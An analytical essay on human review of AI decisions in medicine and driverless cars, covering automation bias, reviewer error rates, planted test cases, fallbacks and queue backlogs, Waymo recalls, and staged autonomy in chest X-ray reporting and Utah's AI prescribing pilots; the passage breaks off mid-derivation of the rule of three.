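*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from a language model called AMIE. Specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. The cardiologists who used AMIE reported that it had probably invented something clinically significant in seven cases (6.5%). When one of them questioned a heart abnormality that AMIE had made up, AMIE corrected itself.

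O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually identify such inventions. The trial can't establish this, because it counted only the ones cardiologists noticed. If they had noticed seven and missed another seven, the reported figure would still be 6.5%. The specialists' ratings are better evidence, since they could reveal errors the cardiologists overlooked. They show that doctors with the model made fewer errors than doctors without it, but not how many of the model's errors the doctors left uncorrected.

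The rare-disease study had the most favourable result. The 42 doctors first gave their own diagnoses, then saw the model's suggestions, with a warning that the suggestions might be wrong, and diagnosed the same cases again. Of the 1,680 pairs of diagnoses, 435 changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

This is weaker evidence that the doctors resist bad advice than it seems. The model's main diagnosis was wrong for only four of the 40 diseases, so at most 168 pairs could test this, and the doctors may have been wrong about many of those from the start. They also gave both diagnoses on the same day and probably remembered their first answers. The study had no comparison group that saw the model's suggestions first.

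The same study shows that doctors can also trust a model too little. They remained wrong in 437 pairs. The model's advice was wrong in 168 pairs, so the doctors kept a wrong diagnosis at least 269 times when the model had suggested the right one. After seeing its advice, mid-career doctors were right 69% of the time and senior doctors 83%, both below the model's 90%.

### The case for removing reviewers

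If a model does better alone than doctors do with its help, a hospital might get more accurate diagnoses by removing the doctors. The lung trial supports this argument, since the displayed prediction was right in 97.7% of readings and the pathologists who saw it were right in 91.7%. They corrected the model 26 times but gave a wrong diagnosis about 340 times when the model had displayed the right one. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning by itself, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without.

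Reviewers' mistakes matter even more when the model's errors are rare. Suppose the hospital group's radiologists review all 94,979 unflagged films and wrongly change one correct answer in 1,000. They would add about 95 errors. If they corrected unseen films at the rate in the lung trial, they would fix about eight of the 36 that the detector misses.

The cost per film caught would also be much higher than the earlier estimate. If review corrects 26 of every 120 errors, the break-even cost of a miss becomes:

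94,979 × 2 / (36 × 26/120) = 189,958 / 7.8 ≈ 24,000 units

Hiding the model's answer would lower this figure, but probably not by much. Even with an unaided accuracy of 39 in 120, the highest consistent with the lung trial, the break-even cost would be about 16,000 units. Difficulty therefore accounts for more than half of the rise from 5,300.

The argument for automation is most convincing when the model is at least as accurate as the people available, an error would do little harm, and patients would benefit a lot from a quicker or cheaper answer. A program that measures narrowing of the lower spine on a scan may meet these conditions, because a surgeon still examines the patient before deciding to operate. Where there are few radiologists, patients may otherwise wait a long time for a reading or never get one. Some screening already works without a specialist. In a trial with 900 diabetic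 patients, also in Sánchez's review, an autonomous system detected 87.2% of cases of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without it.

Some critics object to human review mainly because it gives false reassurance. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that requiring clinicians to approve a model's output shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors, who already lack time and attention. A hospital that counts on its doctors to catch errors may accept a model it would otherwise have rejected. This is a reason to demand more of the model and its developer, whether or not the hospital keeps its reviewers.

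Defenders of review can reply that most of these comparisons use cases that suit the model. The 97.7% figure comes from the 658 cases in the lung trial, and a new disease could lower it without warning. The same model's AUROC for predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes fell from 0.975 in internal tests to 0.849 on patients who arrived later. If a model misses every case of some disease, a reviewer who catches 22% of them is much better than no reviewer. But the hospital doesn't know which films the model will miss, so it has to accept the reviewers' mistakes on many ordinary films to get their help on a few unusual ones.

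Reviewers are also more useful when they have information the model lacks. In most of these experiments they had little, but the cardiology trial was an exception. Two scans gave different measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping, and AMIE attributed the difference to an error in one of them. A cardiologist checked the patient's records and found that both measurements were right, because the patient had received treatment between the scans. A radiologist who knows the patient's symptoms has a similar advantage over a model that is given only the film.

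Good evidence shows that people and models can work well together on familiar tasks. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also covers, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. They also had 44% less reading to do. The trial had no group screened by the model alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed.

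Removing people from routine work may also leave them less able to take over when the model fails. After doctors began to use AI routinely in colonoscopies, the share of examinations in which they found precancerous growths without its help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. These figures come from a single before-and-after study, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. If the effect is real, it also threatens human review, because a radiologist who always has the model's answer gets less practice at reading films without it.

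### Judging before seeing the model's answer

The most direct way to limit automation bias is to have the radiologist record a reading before the system displays the model's answer. The radiologist can still change the reading afterwards, but both versions stay on record. The hospital can then send cases where the first reading and the model disagree to a second radiologist, and count how often radiologists change a correct reading to match a wrong answer from the model.

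The doctors in the rare-disease study worked in this order, and none of them abandoned a correct diagnosis. But the study had no group that worked in the opposite order, so it can't show how much the order helped. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared the two orders, using AI as either a first or a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. This result concerns overall accuracy and doesn't establish which order protects doctors better when the model is wrong.

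If the radiologist judges first, the model saves no time, because the radiologist has to read the whole film unaided. The hospital group could have radiologists judge first only on the films its detector flags, where the model's answer is least reliable, and on a small random sample of the rest.

### Planting errors and keeping reviewers alert

Reviewers see few of the errors they are supposed to catch. If ten radiologists shared the unflagged films equally, each would read about 9,500 a year, of which three or four would show a disease the model was not trained on. That is too few for the radiologists to stay alert to such cases or for the hospital to measure how well they catch them.

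The group could add test films on which it knows the model's displayed answer is wrong. Suppose it plants 100 films that show various diseases but are labeled "normal", and the radiologists catch 60. The 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 50% to 70%. The system must hold back any report on a planted film so that it can't affect a patient's care. The group should also choose subtle and uncommon diseases, because obvious cases of pneumonia would overstate how often reviewers catch the model's errors.

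Planted errors are a sound way to measure review, but whether they improve it depends partly on why reviewers miss errors. If reviewers miss them because they stop looking carefully, knowing that some answers are deliberately wrong might keep them attentive. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) gives evidence of such inattention from an online fact-checking experiment, where people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction. For the film with the unknown disease, that would mean less scrutiny where more is needed. The group could hide the model's confidence from reviewers.

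Lack of effort may not be the whole explanation. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes studies in which nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers rule out a lack of effort or a deliberate decision to defer to the AI, and attribute the problem to a change in how the nurses thought about their patients. Planted errors would help reviewers like these less, because they are already trying. An independent first reading seems more promising, because it lets them think about the patient before they see the model's answer. None of the trials described here tested planted errors as a remedy, so the hospital group should compare its reviewers' results before and after introducing them.

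### Giving reviewers real power to overturn the model

A reviewer with formal authority to change a report may still not use it if doing so brings extra work and the risk of blame. Toro-Tobon gives the example of a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's answer could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overruling it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and risking blame for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

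The hospital group can reduce this imbalance by asking for the same short note whether the radiologist accepts or overrules the model. It can also let radiologists order a further scan without first proving the model wrong. The argument for these measures is based on reasoning about incentives, since none of these trials varied the reviewers' authority. More freedom to overrule would also allow more mistakes, like the roughly 340 wrong diagnoses that pathologists gave in the lung trial when the model was right. The group should therefore check the later diagnosis in a sample of overruled cases, and not treat frequent overruling as a sign of good review.

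### Explanations, warnings and rules set in advance

The evidence on whether a model's explanations help people spot its errors is discouraging. Liu and colleagues let some participants change details of a defendant's profile and see how the prediction changed. In the tasks about defendants, participants found this more useful than a fixed explanation, but it did not make them significantly less likely to accept wrong predictions. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Bokov and colleagues also cite evidence that written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a model's diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

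Plain warnings may do more. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that such warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions. One experiment compared two ways of stating the same error rate, as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. For the hospital group, these would be "right on 94% of films" and "wrong on 6 films in every 100". A warning on every film could soon become routine, so warnings may work better if they appear only on films with high novelty scores.

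People can also use their judgment before the model decides any cases. Lai and colleagues had 240 online workers write rules for when to trust a model that identifies abusive comments. The workers searched for comments containing a particular word, looked at the model's predictions, and added the word to a list if the predictions seemed reliable. The model could then act only on comments that contained a listed word.

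The workers' rules increased the share of reported comments that were truly abusive. A model trained on comments from the same online community did better with these rules than it did alone, and better than simple keyword rules alone. The workers' rules also improved the results of a model trained on a different source, but not enough to beat the simple keyword rules.

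## Planning for more unseen cases than reviewers can handle

The hospital group's detector flags about 14 films a day, and its radiologists have time to review 30. If the flags arose independently, a day with more than 30 would occur about once in 60 years.

Unfamiliar cases often share a cause and arrive together. A new scanner changes every film it takes, and an outbreak can bring many patients with the same new disease to a hospital within weeks. The 60 unseen films the group expects each year could arrive one every six days or all in the same fortnight. Because every hospital in the group runs the same model, the same mistake could happen at all of them at once.

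Driverless taxis provide some of the best-documented examples, because thousands of cars run the same software and regulators publish reports on their failures.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Alphabet's Waymo operates hundreds of driverless taxis.

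Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for an answer on streets that were already jammed. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

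Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. But a small shortage of staff can cause long delays when requests surge. Suppose 5% of the 7,000 crossings needed confirmation within the same five hours, or 70 requests an hour. If each took two minutes, three people could keep up, but two would fall behind by ten requests an hour. After five hours, a car joining the queue would wait 50 minutes. This example is hypothetical because Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or staff.

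Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and that it did not look like a failure of the cars' software. Koopman said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble, and that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

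Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communications, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, so answering requests in order of arrival could be a mistake.

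Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders. The software change should reduce the number of requests, because a car with this information no longer has to assess each dark signal separately. It also removes a human check from some crossings, which is a small loss if staff nearly always confirmed the car's plan, but Waymo hasn't published how often they did. The change helps only with power cuts, whereas suspending the service early, as Koopman recommends, would also work for an earthquake or a flood.

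### Cars that should have stayed stopped

Other Waymo cars have had the opposite problem and moved when they should have stayed still. Waymo reported one such fault to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

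Waymo's cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the system predicts other road users' movements. In some encounters, the system then calculated that a car waiting for a bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. It finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. A novelty score for the bus would probably not have prevented these incidents, because the system had already determined that the cars should stop.

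Asking a person for help did not prevent a later incident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described it in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out.

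Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied, and nobody crashed. The case shows that a car can stop and ask for help, as its designers intended, and still do the wrong thing because the person's answer is wrong. A single case can't show how often remote staff make such mistakes, and the findings don't explain why the agent gave that answer. The December recall report describes no such exchange with remote staff for the earlier incidents, which it attributes to the software.

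In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the school-bus fix was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, so most incidents could fall in the longer period afterwards even if the update made them less frequent. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

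Austin's school district, which had documented 19 incidents, asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and the company refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend service. It would be best to set them before the first incident, because a company deciding during one has to weigh its lost income against a risk it has had little time to study.

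Closed freeway lanes provide the clearest evidence that such failures cluster. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, so 12 of the 13 incidents happened on two days. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority, and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

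The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had allowed it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also recalled 4,488 vehicles, but was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

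A second recall issued the same day covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had corrected this fault before it filed the recall. The fault is relevant to the power-cut remedy because police in San Francisco had to direct traffic at intersections with dark signals, and a car that crosses such intersections more decisively must still wait when an officer tells it to.

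Rivers also cites Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure is an average over all their driving, so it can be correct even if many cars make the same mistake on the day a road closes.

### Choosing a fallback

If no reviewer has answered, the system can stop, hold the case as it is, or take the option that is easiest to reverse. The best choice depends on what happens during the wait.

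| Situation | Possible fallback | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A school bus with its stop arm out | Stay stopped | Other traffic has to wait |
| A dark traffic signal | Treat it as a four-way stop, or pull over before reaching it | Many parked cars can still narrow the street |
| A closed freeway lane ahead | Slow down and move to an open lane | The car may not find a safe gap |
| A flagged X-ray that nobody has read | Hold the report and alert the ward | The patient may go untreated |
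| A housing benefit that is due for renewal | Keep paying until an officer reviews the claim | The office may pay too much |

The last row shows the reversible option. The office can recover an overpayment later, but it may not be able to undo an eviction. For the X-ray, no option is fully reversible, because a disease can get worse before anyone reads the film. A doctor could still examine the patient or order another test without waiting for the report.

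Stopping can be dangerous when other people depend on the system to keep moving. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith wants the industry standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. In Smith's view, a car that just pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop, arguably doesn't qualify for the level of automation at which a car handles its own failures.

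Slowing down can also be the wrong compromise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes a fault in which a Waymo car on a higher-speed road could detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. A car that enters deep water slowly may still be swept away.

A fallback must also work when many cases need it at once. One car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but 50 can block a fire engine. Designers should test the whole fleet using the fallback at the same time, both with and without working communications. A hospital can similarly test what its wards would do with several hundred unread films.

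### How quickly the X-ray queue grows

Suppose the hospital group buys a scanner that takes a quarter of its 274 daily films. The new scanner's images look different from those used to set the novelty threshold, so the detector flags nearly all of them, and it still flags 5% of the films from the other scanners.

- Flags from the new scanner: 274 / 4 ≈ 69 a day
- Flags from the other scanners: 5% of 205 ≈ 10 a day
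- Total: about 79 a day
- Growth of the backlog: 79 − 30 = 49 a day

After two weeks, about 680 films are waiting. If the radiologists read them in order of arrival, a film that joins the queue then will wait about 23 days. If the group corrects the threshold at that point and flags return to 14 a day, the radiologists will have 16 readings a day left for the backlog, which will take another six weeks to clear.

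Even with twice as many reviewers, the backlog would still grow by 19 films a day. Nearly all of the extra work would go on ordinary films, because the detector would flag about 1,100 films in the two weeks and, at the group's usual rate, only about one would show an unseen disease.

The group can avoid most of this by scoring some test films from the scanner before it goes into service. The group should also decide in advance what to do if a backlog grows anyway. For example, it could switch back to the old scanners or call in outside radiologists when the backlog reaches 60 films, or two days of reading. At 49 extra films a day, that would happen on the second day.

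The order of review also matters. If the new scanner's films have the highest novelty scores and the radiologists read those first, they will use all 30 daily readings on that scanner. They will never reach the ten flagged films from the other scanners, any of which might show a rare disease. Raising the threshold until the system flags only 30 films a day has the same effect.

A better plan is to read those ten first and then a random 20 from the new scanner. Reading these 20 a day lets the group check whether the model reads the new images correctly. Confirming an error rate below 2% would take 149 films without an error, or about eight days of reading. Even if the true rate is 1%, the chance of 149 films without an error is only 22%, so the group will probably need a larger sample. Meanwhile, it needs another way to handle the other 49 films a day.

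### Using a few reviews to choose the rest

A hospital could also use its first few reviews to decide which cases to review next. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) describes such a method for detecting attacks on computer networks. A program labels each item of network activity as an attack or harmless, but it may confidently label a new type of attack as harmless, so reviewers who start with its least confident answers can miss these errors.

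The PairAudit method looks for cases whose labels form an unusual pattern with those of connected cases. A harmless server might be connected to many infected devices, so a label that differs from those of connected cases is not always suspicious. The method therefore learns which patterns are normal for cases with similar features.

It then checks whether its suggestions are worth following. If reviewers can examine 1,000 cases, it works like this:

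1. Rank all the cases by the program's uncertainty and provisionally choose the top 1,000.
2. Propose replacing 333 of these with 333 unusual cases from outside the list, and match each new case with one it would replace.
3. Have reviewers examine both cases in 25 randomly chosen pairs.
4. Make the remaining replacements if the new cases are likely to contain more errors, abandon them if that is very unlikely, and otherwise examine more pairs.

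The 50 cases examined in step 3 count towards the 1,000. Because reviewers look at both members of each pair, the 25 pairs take up 25 extra places, and the method drops 25 cases from the end of the original list. Compared with reviewing the original 1,000, the result is:

net gain = errors found in the new cases examined − errors missed in the cases dropped + gain from the remaining replacements, if made

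Tao and Jiang tested PairAudit on four collections of network data, each with one type of attack missing from the training data. Reviewers could examine 10% of the cases. The table shows the average number of errors corrected. It also includes Trust Score, an older method that compares each case with known examples.

| Data and missing attack | Cases reviewed | Least confident first | PairAudit | Trust Score |
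|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, Fuzzers | 2,531 | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| CICIDS, Hulk | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 1,419 | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON, XSS | 1,141 | 383 | 463 | 550 |

Reviewers corrected more errors with PairAudit than with the standard order in all four tests, though they corrected even more with Trust Score in two of them. With PairAudit, they sometimes corrected fewer errors on familiar cases. In the X-IIoTID test, they corrected 461 more errors on the unseen attack but 121 fewer on known types of activity.

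The early check helped in a separate test on a network of physics researchers, where the suggested replacements were poor. Making them without a check would have reduced the number of corrected errors from 1,120 to 863. PairAudit stopped making them after 66 reviews and corrected 1,097 errors.

These results are weaker evidence for hospitals. Tao and Jiang chose the tasks retrospectively and assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, which was far from true of the pathologists in the lung trial. The method also counts every corrected error equally, so a hospital would have to adjust it to give a missed cancer more weight than a false alarm. Nobody has shown that links between patients, such as a shared ward or scanner, are as informative as those between computers.

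Unseen films are also much rarer in the hospital group's ordinary work than in Tao and Jiang's tests. They make up an estimated 0.06% of the group's films, whereas unfamiliar cases made up at least 1% of the cases in each test. If the group chose 25 pairs of films at random, there would be only about a 3% chance of including an unseen film. The method would be more likely to work during an outbreak, when many of the waiting films might show the same new disease and a few reviews could reveal where the rest were likely to be.

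## Extending the model's authority in stages and auditing it

The hospital group could first let its model report eligible normal films at one clinic, have radiologists check each report before it goes out, and relax the checks if the results are good. Some medical systems already decide without a clinician, and others are moving towards this in steps. Their designers restrict which patients the system assesses and what it may conclude, let it decline cases, and gradually reduce human review.

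### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, so patients need regular eye checks. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system it allowed to make a screening decision for this condition without a clinician interpreting the images. The evidence came from the trial of 900 diabetic patients described earlier, published as *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

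The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. People with persistent vision loss or previous laser treatment should see a specialist instead. These exclusions keep out many of the patients least like those in the trial. A nurse can apply them by asking a few questions, without a novelty score.

The system can give only two results, referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months, and neither means that the eye is healthy. A patient with glaucoma but no retinopathy can correctly get the 12-month result, because it concerns only retinopathy. The system misses about one in eight patients with more than mild disease, but the next year's test may catch them. The hospital group's "normal" is a much broader claim, because it rules out every disease visible on a chest film, and many patients will never have a second film that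 could reveal a missed disease.

IDx-DR can also refuse to decide when the photographs are too poor. In the trial, it gave a result for 96.1% of the patients it assessed. Refusals were more common when a different system, from Google, was first used at 11 clinics in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months, often because of poor lighting. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one counts patients and the other counts images. But the Thai figure shows that a clinic's rooms and equipment can affect the number of refusals as much as the model does. Each refusal could also send a patient whose eyes might be fine to a specialist on another day.

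Autonomous eye screening is now established. The FDA cleared two competitors, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, and American clinics have had a billing code for such tests since 2021.

### Reporting normal chest X-rays

For chest X-rays, the usual restriction is that the program may report a film as normal but must pass every other film to a radiologist. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol recommend a version of this called case allocation, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Case allocation closely resembles the delegated autonomy that Jia and colleagues propose. ChestLink, a program of this kind, received European certification in 2022.

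Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on films from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. It recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films (99.1%), including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' radiologists had identified about 72% of the abnormal films in their reports, though they may have left out old or harmless findings that the researchers counted. ChestLink cleared only 120 of the 429 normal films, or 7.8% of all the films.

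The share of unreviewed reports that would be wrong depends on how common abnormal films are, as well as on the detection rate of 99.1%. On the Danish films, ChestLink would have issued 130 "normal" reports, 10 of them (7.7%) for abnormal films. That share is high because nearly three-quarters of those films were abnormal. If ChestLink performed equally well on the hospital group's films, a tenth of which are abnormal, it would report about 25,200 normal films and 91 abnormal ones as normal each year. About 0.4% of its "normal" reports would then be wrong, and the radiologists would have a quarter fewer films to read.

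In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner and colleagues (2024) tested another program on radiographs from 1,961 patients. With the threshold set to detect at least 98% of abnormal films, it could clear 24.5% to 52.7% of the normal ones. It had no more critical misses than the radiologists' reports, but its mistakes were more serious on average. The researchers suggested this was because radiologists consider the patient's circumstances, which the program has no information about. Both studies used existing films, so no patient was sent home based on an unreviewed report.

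Regulators have been slow to approve such systems. In 2020, after an FDA workshop, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the agency to wait before creating a route to approval for autonomous AI in radiology. According to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they also objected to programs that only identify normal examinations. They argued that many programs perform poorly when patients and equipment vary, and that nobody had a way to ensure that performance would last. Four years later, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, reported that still only a few autonomous models had been approved, in a limited number of markets.

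### The radiologists' debate

At RSNA's meeting in December 2025, two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated whether AI should read chest X-rays alone. Saurabh Jha, arguing in favour, compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine performs and no pathologist repeats. He argued that radiologists should control the quality of the whole process but not read every film. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports that Jha proposed limiting the AI's reports on portable X-rays to the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs are better or worse aerated than before, and whether a lung has collapsed.

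Warren Gefter replied that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. One had reported a left hip prosthesis on a chest X-ray, and others referred to earlier scans that did not exist. Gefter also said autonomous reading would need a way to detect changes in performance continuously and in real time, and that none existed. But Gefter accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks, such as identifying normal films or screening for tuberculosis in places with few doctors, and said autonomous use was already under way there.

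RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reports that in an informal poll by the meeting's daily bulletin, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist whom the organisers asked to judge the debate, thought AI was not ready to work alone. She had compared four models that write reports and found unsupported statements in 5% to 55% of their output, depending on the model. One of her conditions for autonomy is that a model make no such statements. That is a stricter standard than radiologists meet, since Knowable Magazine gives an estimated average error rate of 3% to 5% for people who interpret diagnostic images. Her figures also come from models that write text, so they are weak evidence about a classifier that can only clear a film or pass it on.

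Jha and Gefter disagree less than the poll suggests, because Jha's proposal is itself a narrow task. They differ mainly over what a chest X-ray is for. A cell counter measures a quantity the laboratory chose in advance, and staff can test it on a sample with a known count. An X-ray can work in much the same way for an intensive care patient whose breathing tube may have moved. For a patient with an unexplained cough, the doctor wants to know about anything unusual, including diseases nobody thought to ask about. Jha's argument is therefore stronger for follow-up films, and Gefter's for first ones. If the model answered only Jha's questions about the film with the unknown disease, it would still miss the disease, but it would not report the chest as normal.

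### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, an AI system can now prescribe a drug to a patient for the first time. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend certain rules so that a company can test a product. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health used this arrangement to start a one-year pilot of an app that prescribes acne treatments. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles.

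The Nolla app is for adults with mild to moderate acne, and people with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The app prescribes only topical treatments, and clinicians handle any other drug, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

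ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how Nolla plans to reduce human review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews all of them afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

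Nolla remains responsible for the results. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the app's output.

Two other companies use AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. Doctronic covers about 190 common medicines, and Legion covers psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Legion's system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. The table draws on ABC News for Nolla, Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) for Doctronic, and a Utah Department of Commerce briefing for Legion.

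| Pilot | Physician reviews before release | Physician reviews afterwards | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% sample each month |
| Doctronic | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 in each group | Random samples |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement required | Next 1,000, with over 99% required | Random samples each month |

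In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, which began in January, its system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to physicians, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026). Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or 97% after a second physician's review. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate. Doctronic would miss a 95% target like Nolla's at 91% agreement but meet it at 97%, so a regulator should decide how to count disagreements before a pilot begins.

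High agreement may also overstate safety if the physicians see the AI's answer first. In the lung trial, when pathologists misdiagnosed a case that the model had also got wrong, they usually gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model. Nolla's two physicians review its prescriptions independently of each other, but both start from what the app has written.

Nonalgorithmic cites figures from the radio station KUER showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests without human help from January to September, far fewer than the 72% might suggest. A hospital predicting its savings should therefore count completed cases rather than recommendations.

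In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason to continue the first stage, but it can't justify moving to a stage in which no physician approves renewals beforehand. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the programme. According to KSL, the state involved members of the medical board in Nolla's pilot from the start.

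### What 100 or 500 patients can reveal

Suppose Nolla's app seriously harms one patient in 1,000, perhaps because a rash that looks like acne has another cause. The chance that none of the first 100 patients is harmed is 0.999^100, or about 90%. For 500 patients, it is about 61%. The app would probably finish both early stages without this failure occurring.

The general version of this calculation is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

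(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

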